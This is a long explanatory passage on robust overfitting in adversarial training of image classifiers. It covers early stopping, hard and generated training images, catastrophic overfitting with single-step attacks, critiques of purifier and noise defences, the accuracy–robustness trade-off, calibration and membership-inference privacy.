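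The usual remedies for overfitting helped less than stopping early. On an 18-layer ResNet, early stopping gave 53.1% robust accuracy. Networks trained to the end reached 44.8% with the best weight decay setting, 51.2% with cutout (which blanks out a patch of each training image), and 50.9% with mixup (which blends pairs of images).

Early stopping also changed how researchers judged earlier progress. TRADES had seemed a large improvement on ordinary adversarial training, with a published robust error of 43.4%. Rice and colleagues found that this figure depended on using an early checkpoint, and that the error rose to 50.6% when training continued. The best checkpoint from ordinary adversarial training had a robust error of 42.3% with the same network architecture and type of attack.

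### Clean accuracy is a poor guide to when to stop

In the main CIFAR-10 run, choosing between the two checkpoints by clean accuracy would have meant picking the final one. Its clean accuracy was half a percentage point higher, but its robust accuracy was 8.2 points lower.

Clean accuracy doesn't always rise, however. It fell in both ImageNet runs and on CIFAR-100 with L2 perturbations. *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) describes clean accuracy as continuing to improve during robust overfitting, while *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) reports a drop of about two points on CIFAR-10. The direction seems to depend on the data and the training method, so clean validation accuracy may peak long after robust validation accuracy or close to the same time.

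The safer rule is to attack the validation images at each checkpoint and stop when robust accuracy peaks. When Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 training images for this purpose, the checkpoint they chose had 53.1% robust accuracy on the test set. The best checkpoint of the run had 53.3%, so even a small validation set was enough to find a checkpoint close to the best.

For networks trained to resist several kinds of perturbation at once, *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) similarly recommends choosing the checkpoint that correctly classifies the largest share of validation images under every kind. Muon, a recent method for updating weights, reached about 40 to 44% on this measure within 10 to 15 epochs, when ordinary gradient descent was still at 25 to 35%. Several of the Muon runs later showed robust overfitting.

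### Too little data for a harder task

Wang and colleagues write that the cause of robust overfitting is still debated but is widely believed to be a training set that is too small. According to *Does Order Matter* (2026), earlier work has shown that learning to resist attacks can take far more labelled images than learning to classify clean ones, even on very simple data.

An invented example shows why. Suppose each image has 3,072 pixel values, and each value averages 0.02 above neutral grey in one class and 0.02 below it in the other. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 hides this signal in any single pixel. A linear classifier estimates the signal by reversing the signs for one class and then averaging all the training images. An attacker can change each pixel value by up to 0.01, half the size of the signal.

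| Training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 95% | 45% |
| 250 | Almost 100% | 95% |
| 2,500 | Almost 100% | 98% |

With 25 images, the estimate for each pixel is mostly noise. On a clean image these errors largely cancel out, because the image's noise is unrelated to them. But an attacker who knows the weights can shift every pixel in the direction that makes its error push the output toward the wrong class, so the errors add up.

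A shortage of data explains why robust accuracy is low on new images, but not why it falls during training. The drop must come from something the network learns late in training.

### Memorised images

One possible explanation is memorisation. Under standard training, it can make a network misclassify inputs close to mislabelled images. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) compared the most robust checkpoint of an adversarially trained network with the last one, using test images that only the earlier checkpoint classified correctly under attack. The last checkpoint still classified these images correctly when they were unperturbed, but it took a smaller perturbation to fool it than to fool the earlier one. The paper attributes this to memorised noise in the training images, which an attacker can use to outweigh correctly learned features.

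*Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) found conditions under which such memorisation is harmless. In its theory and its tests on artificial data, an overfitted network was robust only if the number of training images times the square of the signal-to-noise ratio was large enough. Halving the signal would therefore require four times as many images. The tests used 2 to 22 training images, so they illustrate the theory but don't give a threshold for photographs.

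### Hard images

Memorisation matters most for images that the network can't learn any other way. *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) ranked the CIFAR-10 training images by their average loss over a training run. The aeroplanes with the lowest loss looked much alike, while those with the highest were varied and untypical, and some of these were ambiguous or wrongly labelled.

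They then trained 18-layer ResNets on sets of 10,000 images, using PGD at 8/255. Robust accuracy on the test set didn't decline with the easiest images, but with random ones it peaked and then fell as usual. The network trained on the hardest images eventually fitted them, but did hardly better than guessing on the test set. Longer training and different optimisers made no difference. Standard training on the hardest images still produced a usable classifier.

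When Liu and colleagues trained on the full dataset, the loss on the easiest tenth of the images fell first. The loss on the hardest tenth fell mainly in the late epochs, while robust test accuracy was declining. This timing fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, because other things also change late in training.

Liu and colleagues' theory suggests why fitting hard images should do harm. A network that fits images with unpredictable labels, at every point within the radius around each image, must change its output steeply over short distances. They proved a lower limit on this steepness, and the limit rises as the training loss falls, the images get harder and the radius grows. They also estimated an upper limit for the trained networks, which at a radius of 8/255 was about 39 times as high for the hardest images as for the easiest. Neither limit measures the distance from a test image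 to the decision boundary, and the estimated limit may be far above the true steepness.

*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) also found that robust overfitting depends on the radius. In networks trained at 2/255, 4/255, 6/255 and 8/255, it was severe at the larger radii and fairly slight at 2/255.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* that removing the 10,000 hardest CIFAR-10 training images raised robust accuracy from 51.80% to 53.36%, even though the training set was a fifth smaller. Clean accuracy fell from 87.19% to 84.70%. Removing the 10,000 easiest images instead lowered robust accuracy to 49.71% and left clean accuracy almost unchanged. The hard images therefore helped the network classify clean images but made it less robust.

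A further test suggests that the network learned the hard images individually. Robust accuracy on the 5,000 hardest images reached up to 100% when Lee and colleagues included them in training, but was 0% when they left them out. The selection partly explains this contrast, because a network would likely also fail on images it keeps getting wrong if it hadn't trained on them.

When Lee and colleagues deleted hard images, robust accuracy improved until they had removed about a fifth of the training set, then began to decline. Liu and colleagues found that adding harder images still helped if they stopped training early. Lee and colleagues therefore propose keeping every image but softening its label in proportion to its difficulty, so that the network is trained to be less certain about the hardest ones.

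### When longer training helps

If a shortage of data causes the decline, more images should remove it. Rebuffi and colleagues trained a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 with TRADES for 400 epochs. Without extra data, robust accuracy fell soon after the learning rate dropped. When they added 500,000 small web images labelled by another classifier, the decline disappeared.

Wang and colleagues did the same with images from a diffusion model, which generates pictures by gradually removing noise. They trained classifiers for 400 epochs with different numbers of generated images and measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack at 8/255.

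| Generated images | Best epoch | Robust accuracy, best epoch | Robust accuracy, last epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91 | 54.37% | 45.29% |
| 50,000 | 171 | 55.71% | 48.85% |
| 100,000 | 274 | 58.85% | 53.42% |
| 200,000 | 365 | 59.91% | 59.11% |
| 500,000 | 395 | 62.76% | 62.77% |
| 1 million | 394 | 63.35% | 63.50% |
| 20 million | 399 | 64.27% | 64.16% |

The best epoch moved steadily towards the end of training, and the loss of robustness fell from nine points to zero. With 20 million images, training for longer helped. In a separate series of runs, robust accuracy at the last epoch rose from 63.84% after 400 epochs to 67.30% after 2,400, and clean accuracy rose from 91.45% to 92.54%.

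Part of the benefit could have come from repeating the original images less often. Wang and colleagues defined an epoch as 50,000 images, regardless of how many they had generated, and in this series only a fifth of the images in each epoch were originals. In 400 epochs the network trained on each original about 80 times, fewer than the 86 epochs it took for robustness to peak in a comparable run without generated images. But in 2,400 epochs it trained on each one about 480 times and still didn't overfit, so less repetition can't be the whole explanation.

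The diffusion model had learned only from the CIFAR-10 training images, so it gave the classifier many more variations on those photographs but no new ones. This suggests that the number of distinct images matters as well as the amount of information in the original dataset. As the number of generated images grew, accuracy fell on the training images and rose on the test images, as one would expect if the network could no longer memorise all the training images.

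Image quality also affected robust accuracy. With a million images of the best quality, it was 63.35%. When Wang and colleagues cut the diffusion model's sampling from 20 steps to five, the images resembled real ones less closely and robust accuracy fell to 57.78%.

Some methods reduce robust overfitting without extra images. Rebuffi and colleagues found that CutMix, which replaces part of one image with part of another, prevented the decline in robustness. It worked best with weight averaging, which keeps a second copy of the network with a running average of recent weights. Averaging alone wasn't enough, because newer, less robust weights gradually replace the older ones in the average. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) instead changes the training formulation so that the attack and the weight update optimise separate objectives. Its best and last checkpoints on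 CIFAR-10 were about equally robust, but the best was only comparable to those of older methods. The benefit was mainly that nobody had to work out when to stop training.

### Sudden collapse in single-step training

A much faster failure can occur when researchers save computing time by replacing PGD with single-step FGSM. *SORA* (2026) describes this failure, catastrophic overfitting, as a sudden fall in accuracy under multi-step attacks, to 0% within a few epochs, while accuracy under FGSM rises rapidly. In *Robust Overfitting Does Matter*, Tang and Zhang (2024) trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 with FGSM. It correctly classified 86.33% of clean test images and 94.41% of FGSM images, but only 0.18% of images perturbed by 20 steps of PGD.

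Because each FGSM image depends on a single gradient, the network can lower its training loss by learning to recognise these images without becoming robust to other perturbations within the radius. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the FGSM pattern to the trigger in a backdoored network, a planted pattern that makes the network give a chosen answer. The network scores higher on FGSM images than on clean ones, which supports this comparison because the perturbation seems to help it identify the class.

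Catastrophic overfitting is therefore a form of gradient masking, whereas robust overfitting is a failure to generalise. Rice and colleagues tell them apart by running PGD on the training images. This exposes catastrophic overfitting immediately, because the network fails on those images too, but it can't detect robust overfitting, because accuracy on attacked training images is still rising. A network can avoid one and still show the other. When Rice and colleagues reduced the FGSM step from 10/255 to 7/255, robust accuracy no longer collapsed suddenly, but it still declined slowly from 46.3% to 40.2%.

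Weight averaging also affects catastrophic overfitting and robust overfitting differently. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) found that an FGSM-trained network lost its robustness in only 75 batches. Its clean accuracy kept rising, and a copy with averaged weights stayed robust. In other runs, the averaged copy collapsed many epochs later or never. An average changes too slowly to follow a sudden shift in the weights, but it does follow the gradual drift behind robust overfitting.

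*SORA* lists other remedies, including starting FGSM from a random point, adding more noise, adjusting the step size, and penalising networks whose gradients point in different directions within the radius.

### A purifier built on the collapse

Two papers from 2024 argue that catastrophic overfitting can be useful. Tang and Zhang, who call it "FGSM robust overfitting", deliberately train a network until it overfits catastrophically and then add a step at test time. The network predicts a label for the image, an FGSM step of 8/255 moves the image away from that label, and the network classifies the result. A clean image becomes an ordinary FGSM image, which this network classifies well. If an attacker has pushed the image into the wrong class, moving it away from that class should return it to the correct one.

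| Attack at 8/255 | Accuracy with the purifier |
|---|---|
| None | 86.25% |
| FGSM | 61.41% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 79.06% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 80.50% |
| AutoAttack | 76.34% |

These figures suggest that the PGD attack was failing, because a single FGSM step lowered accuracy more than 20 steps of PGD, and 100 steps of PGD lowered it less than 20. The true robust accuracy can't be above 61.41%, the accuracy under FGSM. If correct, the PGD figures would be remarkable for an 18-layer network trained without extra data, since the much larger networks of Wang and colleagues reached 70.69% under AutoAttack with 50 million generated images.

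The likely reason is that the attacks targeted the network without its purifier. Tang and Zhang attribute the low FGSM score to the purifier pushing an FGSM image further in the same direction, as if the attacker had used 16/255. That would happen only if the attacker had ignored the purifier. If so, the test has the same weakness as the transferred examples of Deniz, Pedraza and their colleagues.

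Tang and Zhang claim that the method also withstands adaptive attacks, which take the defence into account, but the attacks they list are standard. An attacker who knew about the purifier could choose a perturbation that still worked after purification. The purifier uses only the sign of a gradient, which blocks the usual gradient calculation, so the attacker would have to approximate that step or run a gradient-free attack on the complete system.

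Even without such an attack, a purifier variant that incorporates TRADES kept only 31.52% accuracy in one of their tests, which used TI-DIM, an attack designed to transfer between networks. It kept 74.94% under AutoAttack. An ordinary TRADES network kept 55.14% under TI-DIM and 48.97% under AutoAttack.

### Random noise as a defence

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Overfitting*, studied which parts of a collapsed network respond to an attack. They found that the perturbation mainly raised activations in a few channels (the separate feature maps within a layer) and left much of the useful information about the image intact. They therefore added random noise of up to 16/255 to every pixel value at test time, hoping to disrupt the perturbation without obscuring the image.

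The best network classified 88.45% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly and 43.53% under AutoAttack at 16/255, twice the usual radius. A network trained to avoid the collapse classified 64.08% of clean images correctly and 27.37% under the same attack. Noise was added in both attack tests.

The noise accounts for most of the apparent robustness. In another experiment, collapsed networks had 0% accuracy under AutoAttack without noise and about 25 to 27% with it. Adding noise to a network with standard training didn't help, so the collapse changes how the network responds. But the attacks may only be finding fragile perturbations that noise easily disrupts, while others that would withstand it exist nearby.

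To find perturbations that work on most random draws of the noise, an attacker would average the gradient over many draws. Zhao and colleagues list no attack of this kind, and their results already varied a great deal with the strength of the attack. The best network's accuracy fell from 66.27% under ten steps of PGD to 58.48% under 50. It was 62.03% under one of AutoAttack's components alone and 43.53% under the full set.

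They also tested a collapsed network on adversarial images made with networks that hadn't collapsed, and few of those images fooled it. An attack on the complete system, with its random noise included in the calculation, would be a much harder test.

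## How much clean accuracy is lost, and is the exchange a good one?

An overfitted classifier that resists attacks better is useful only if the gain in robustness is worth the loss of clean accuracy. None of the experiments that trained past the validation peak include figures for both, so the trade-off can't be calculated from them. Adversarial training causes a measurable loss of clean accuracy, and any other method of improving robustness has to be compared with it.

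### What the experiments measured

The table shows how clean accuracy and robustness changed between an earlier and a later point in training. "Plotted" means that the paper shows a curve but doesn't give the exact value.

| Experiment | Clean accuracy | Robustness | Attack and radius | Adversarial images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deniz and colleagues, LeNet-5, CIFAR-10 | Fell (plotted) | Accuracy on images that fooled the peak checkpoint rose from 0% (plotted) | FGSM, 0.1; DeepFool, no fixed radius | Transferred |
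| Pedraza and colleagues, LeNet, CIFAR-10 | Fell (plotted) | Attack success fell to 50–60% | Carlini-Wagner, no fixed radius | Transferred |
| Lyu and Li, MNIST | 99.3% to 99.1% | Robust accuracy rose at L2 radii above about 0.2 (plotted) | Carlini-Wagner, several L2 radii | Fresh |
| Papyan and colleagues, 21 networks | Median gain of 0.35 points | Perturbation size relative to the image rose by a median of 0.025 | DeepFool, no fixed radius | Fresh |
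| Humayun and colleagues, ResNet, CIFAR-10 | Level (plotted) | Robust accuracy rose almost to clean accuracy (plotted) | PGD, 10 steps, 0.03 to 0.20 | Fresh |
| Fahradyan and colleagues, ViT Tiny, CIFAR-10 | 71.9% at the end | Robust accuracy rose | Shortened AutoAttack, 0.0025 | Fresh |
| Gomes, two ResNet-18s, CIFAR-10 | 81.5% to 97.5% | 0% to 0% | AutoAttack, 8/255 | Fresh |
| Rice and colleagues, adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 86.1% to 86.6% | 56.8% to 48.6% | PGD, 10 steps, 8/255 | Fresh |
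| Rice and colleagues, adversarial training, ImageNet | 63.0% to 49.5% | 37.3% to 14.5% | PGD, 4/255 | Fresh |
| Wang and colleagues, adversarial training with 20 million generated images, CIFAR-10 | 91.5% to 92.5% | 63.8% to 67.3% | AutoAttack, 8/255 | Fresh |

Clean accuracy and robustness can rise or fall in any combination. In Lyu and Li's experiment, clean accuracy fell slightly while robustness rose. When Rice and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose while robustness fell. Both fell on ImageNet, and both rose when Wang and colleagues had enough generated images. A loss of clean accuracy therefore doesn't consistently come with a gain in robustness.

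The robustness figures can't be ranked against each other because they measure different things. Rice and colleagues attacked each network directly. Pedraza and colleagues used images from another checkpoint, with much smaller perturbations, so their success rate of 50 to 60% doesn't show that their overfitted network was as robust as an adversarially trained one, even if both kept about 40 to 50% of their correct answers. Papyan and colleagues measured perturbation length, which can't be converted into a share of images without knowing how the lengths vary from image to image.

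Gomes's two networks are the only ones in the table that had standard training and have figures for both clean accuracy and robust accuracy under a strong attack. They show no gain in robustness.

### Comparing models on two scales

A fair comparison starts by plotting each model's clean accuracy against its robust accuracy, with every model tested on the same images, at the same radius and with the same attack. If one model does better than another on both, there is no reason to use the weaker one, whatever the user's priorities. The remaining models form a frontier, along which more of one kind of accuracy means less of the other.

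The four models below are invented, and three of them are checkpoints from one standard training run. The perturbation radius is 1/255 because all three checkpoints would probably have close to zero robust accuracy at 8/255.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 1/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | 70% | 30% |
| Validation peak | 78% | 34% |
| Overfitted checkpoint | 73% | 38% |
| Adversarially trained model | 75% | 70% |

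The validation-peak checkpoint has higher clean and robust accuracy than the early checkpoint, so the early one can be ruled out. The overfitted checkpoint has four points more robust accuracy than the peak and five points less clean accuracy, so it would remain an option if the three checkpoints were the only choices. But the adversarially trained model has higher clean and robust accuracy than the overfitted checkpoint, which an experimenter who compares only checkpoints from a single run would miss.

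The choice between the validation-peak checkpoint and the adversarially trained model depends on how often attacks happen. If an attacker perturbs a share *a* of the images, the peak checkpoint's overall accuracy is 78 − 44*a* percent and the adversarially trained model's is 75 − 5*a* percent. The adversarially trained model is more accurate once attackers perturb about 8% of the images. The overfitted checkpoint does better than the peak checkpoint only once they perturb 56%.

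A model can be a poor choice even if no other single model beats it on both clean and robust accuracy. Suppose the overfitted checkpoint had 76% clean accuracy, so that neither the peak checkpoint nor the adversarially trained model beat it on both measures. A user could instead send each image at random to one of those two models, with a one-third chance of using the peak checkpoint and a two-thirds chance of using the adversarially trained model. That would also give 76% clean accuracy, but at least 58% robust accuracy, compared with 38% for the overfitted checkpoint.

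Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, argues against combining clean and adversarial accuracy into one score, because any weighting hides information. That is a good reason to publish both figures, but anyone choosing a model still needs to estimate how often it will be attacked and how serious each kind of error would be.

### The price of adversarial training

Papers on robust classifiers usually compare them with other robust classifiers, which doesn't show how much clean accuracy they lost. Bunzel took 98 robust CIFAR-10 models from the RobustBench leaderboard and, for each, looked up the accuracy of a standard model of the same or a similar design. The robust models averaged 87.49% clean accuracy and 53.44% under AutoAttack at 8/255. Their clean accuracy was on average 7.59 points below that of their standard counterparts and 12.01 points below that of the best standard model of any design,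 which reaches 99.50%.

Standard networks have essentially no robust accuracy at this radius, so the robust models lost, on average, about one point of clean accuracy for every seven points of robust accuracy they gained. On CIFAR-100, they lost 17.47 points of clean accuracy and averaged 32.12% robust accuracy, a gain of less than two points for each point lost. On ImageNet, at half the radius, they lost 8.52 points and averaged 46.69%.

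These averages are rough, partly because Bunzel found an exact match for only 41 of the CIFAR-10 models and used a related design for another 55. The average loss among the exact matches was similar, though, at 7.92 points. The published baselines also came from different training recipes. Some robust models had extra training data that their standard counterparts lacked, so the accuracy loss could be larger with equal data.

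Even so, the averages give a standard for judging overfitting. A network that lost five points of clean accuracy by training past its peak would need about 35% robust accuracy at 8/255 to match the average adversarially trained model. In the experiments with standard training, only Humayun and colleagues' ResNet came near that figure, and they tested it with ten steps of PGD.

### The best results on CIFAR-10

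Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained networks of many sizes on different amounts of generated data. They fitted formulas to the results and used them to predict the best network size and amount of data for a given compute budget. Their largest network reached 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. This set a record, and the network was still first on RobustBench in April 2026.

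| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16 (2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% | More than 10^21 operations, 300 million generated images |
| The same network with MeanSparse (2024) | 93.60% | 73.10% | Altered after training |
| ViT-B/2 (2026) | 95.13% | 72.03% | 2,000 epochs, 50 million generated images |
| WideResNet-82-8 (2024) | 93.11% | 71.59% | About 2 × 10^20 operations |
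| WideResNet-70-16 (2023) | 93.25% | 70.69% | About 2 × 10^20 operations, 50 million generated images |
| MixedNUTS (2024) | 95.19% | 69.71% | Combines a robust network with a standard one |
| Rice and colleagues' network (2020) | 85.34% | 53.42% | No extra images |
| Standard WideResNet-28-10 | 94.78% | 0.0% | Standard training |

MeanSparse removes small variations in a trained network's features. Under an attack adapted to the method, its robust accuracy is 73.10%, slightly below that of the unaltered network. Bunzel's comparison still uses the earlier figure of 75.28% under AutoAttack, which had seemed to set a record.

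The vision transformer has passed the 2024 record on clean accuracy only. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) combined adversarial training with a reward for producing features similar to those inside a diffusion model. This raised the transformer's clean accuracy from 94.35% to 95.13% and its robust accuracy from 71.31% to 72.03%. The method helped more when training used no generated images, raising a smaller WideResNet's clean accuracy from 84.62% to 89.18% and its robust accuracy from 55.27% to 57.71%.

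Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026), in *A combination of noise and bilateral filters*, report a robust accuracy 0.6 points above the previous best with about 35% of the training computation. In their abstract, however, they rank the method second under AutoAttack. They add random noise to each image and then smooth it with a filter that preserves edges, both in training and in use. Random noise makes standard AutoAttack unreliable. On one of their smaller networks, the method appeared to raise robust accuracy from 58.28% to 67.24%, but an attack that accounted for the randomness reduced it to 62.36%, removing more than half of the apparent gain. For this reason, RobustBench excludes defences that rely on randomness, as Huang and colleagues note.

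On the plot, the largest WideResNet, the vision transformer and MixedNUTS are all on the frontier, since none of them beats another on both clean and robust accuracy. The vision transformer has higher clean accuracy than the standard WideResNet-28-10 and 72 points more robust accuracy. It may still have lost some clean accuracy in becoming robust, since it trained on 50 million extra images and the best standard models are still more than four points ahead of it on clean images.

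Adversarial training takes much more computation than the loss of clean accuracy suggests. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that an adversarial training step takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. They also found that the total number of operations in adversarial training is close to 7,822 times the number of weights times the number of training images, counting repeats. By these figures, 200 epochs of standard training for a WideResNet-28-10 would take about 3 × 10^17 operations, so the record network used more than 3,000 times as much. Raising robust accuracy from 71.59% to 73.71% took roughly five times the computation or more.

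### Must accuracy and robustness conflict?

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) gives the best-known argument that robustness and clean accuracy must trade off. It uses a constructed dataset with two classes, +1 and −1. Each example has one strong feature, which equals the correct class 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. Each example also has many weak features, which are mostly random noise but lean very slightly towards the correct class.

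A classifier might average 3,072 weak features, each with a mean of 0.054 in the direction of the correct class and noise of standard deviation 1. A single feature is almost useless, but the average identifies the class 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can change each feature by 0.108 can shift its mean to −0.054, which makes the classifier wrong 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong feature, which is either +1 or −1, is right 95% of the time with or without the attack, because a change of 0.108 can't flip the feature's sign.

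Tsipras and colleagues proved that every classifier faces a trade-off between clean and robust accuracy on their data. A classifier with clean error δ has robust accuracy of at most 19δ.

| Clean accuracy | Highest possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 95% | 95% |
| 97% | 57% |
| 99% | 19% |
| 99.9% | 1.9% |

In this example, clean accuracy falls because the classifier stops using weak features. This conflict between accuracy and robustness is unrelated to overfitting and would remain with unlimited training data. An overfitted network loses accuracy because it has learned chance patterns in its training set. If it still relies on weak features and has also estimated them badly, it will do worse on both clean and attacked images. The theorem is no reason to think that losing accuracy through overfitting brings robustness.

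Bunzel cites the theorem as showing that the trade-off is inherent, but the proof applies to the constructed data, and only experiments can show whether photographs are similar. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet classifiers and found that smaller perturbations were generally enough to fool the more accurate ones. AlexNet, an old and comparatively inaccurate network, was among the hardest to fool. Pedraza and colleagues cited this study as related evidence for the trade-off they reported.

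Comparing finished networks of different designs can't show that accuracy caused the vulnerability. The networks differed in depth, layer size and whether they used batch normalisation, which can lower robustness by itself. The study found that design mattered more than network size. It also tested each network only at the end of training, so it can't show what happens when one network trains for longer.

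Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) replied to the pessimistic view in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*. They found that the closest two CIFAR-10 images from different classes were about 0.21 apart in L-infinity distance. Perturbations of 8/255 could make two images meet only if they were within 0.063 of each other. The classes are therefore more than three times as far apart as they need to be, whereas the classes in Tsipras and colleagues' example are not so well separated in their weak features.

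Yang and colleagues proved from this that a perfectly accurate and robust classifier can exist. It measures an image's distance from the nearest possible member of each class and chooses the closer class. If the classes are 0.21 apart, no perturbation below 0.105 can change the answer on a genuine image. But the proof assumes access to every possible image of each class. With only the training images to compare against, the method becomes a 1-nearest-neighbour classifier, which gets well under half of the CIFAR-10 test images right. They concluded that the conflict between accuracy and robustness comes from current training methods, and recommended combining robust training with techniques that improve generalisation, such as dropout, which switches off random units during training.

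Bartoldson and colleagues' formulas predict that robust accuracy would level off near 90% even with unlimited computation and perfect generated data, a limit that can't be inferred from the distances between existing images. To find out why, three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 looked at the 2,629 attacked test images that had fooled the record network. They judged 727 of them invalid because no object was clear any longer or the picture now seemed to show another class. If people got all the other attacked images right, average human accuracy would be 90.46%.

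A picture of a horse can therefore be far from every deer in the dataset and still be within 8/255 of an image that looks like a deer. Only three people judged the images, and all of them worked on the project, so the exact share of invalid images is uncertain. Excluding the invalid images raises the record network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%, which still leaves plenty of room for improvement before any unavoidable conflict with clean accuracy.

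Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, attributes part of the conflict between clean accuracy and robustness to the network's final layer. The usual final layer multiplies an image's features by a set of weights for each class. Wang argues that it reacts more strongly to small changes than a layer that chooses the class whose centre is closest to the features, and that this sensitivity helps it separate similar classes but also helps an attacker. With standard training, a ResNet-34 with the distance-based layer kept much more of its accuracy under a weak attack than one with the usual layer.

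But the layer's rule can't be the whole reason. The squared distance from features z to a centre w is ‖z‖² − 2z·w + ‖w‖². The ‖z‖² term is the same for every class, so the closest centre is the one with the largest value of z·w − ‖w‖²/2, which an ordinary final layer can also compute. The difference must come from the features each network learned, or from an attack that works less well on distances.

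Huang and colleagues provide the most practical evidence against a fixed exchange rate between clean and robust accuracy. They raised both without changing the network design or the training images, so the earlier networks can't have been at the limit. Some conflict between the two may remain at the limit, but nobody knows where that is.

### Overconfidence and leaked training data

An overfitted classifier has problems that neither axis of the plot shows, including less reliable stated confidence. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) grouped test images by the network's confidence and compared the average confidence in each group with the share classified correctly. If a network is 95% confident about each of 100 images and classifies 80 correctly, the gap is 15 points. For a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, the average gap was about 16.5 points.

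Overconfidence can grow without any loss of accuracy. In one training run, test error fell from 29% to 27% while the loss on the test images was rising. Overconfidence is also easy to correct. Dividing all the logits by one well-chosen number reduced the ResNet's average gap between confidence and accuracy to about 1.3 points without changing its answers.

Training past the validation peak also reduces privacy, and this loss is harder to undo. In a membership inference attack, an attacker tries to work out whether an image was in the training set. The simplest method is to guess "yes" whenever the network classifies the image correctly. Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues showed in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (2018) that this method's success depends directly on the gap between training and test accuracy. If half the images come from the training set, the method's accuracy is 50% plus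 half the gap. For a network with 88% training accuracy and 78% test accuracy at its validation peak, the method's accuracy is 55%. If further training changes the network's figures to 100% and 73%, the method's accuracy rises to 63.5%.

Adversarial training can reveal even more about which images a network was trained on. In *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019) identified the training images of CIFAR-10 networks with about 57% accuracy after standard training and about 75% after adversarial training with PGD. Robust overfitting helps explain the difference, because when a network resists adversarial attacks much better on its training images than on new ones, an intruder has another way to tell them apart. Stopping when robust validation accuracy peaks should therefore reduce the leak and improve robustness, whereas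 training a standard network past its validation peak makes the leak worse.
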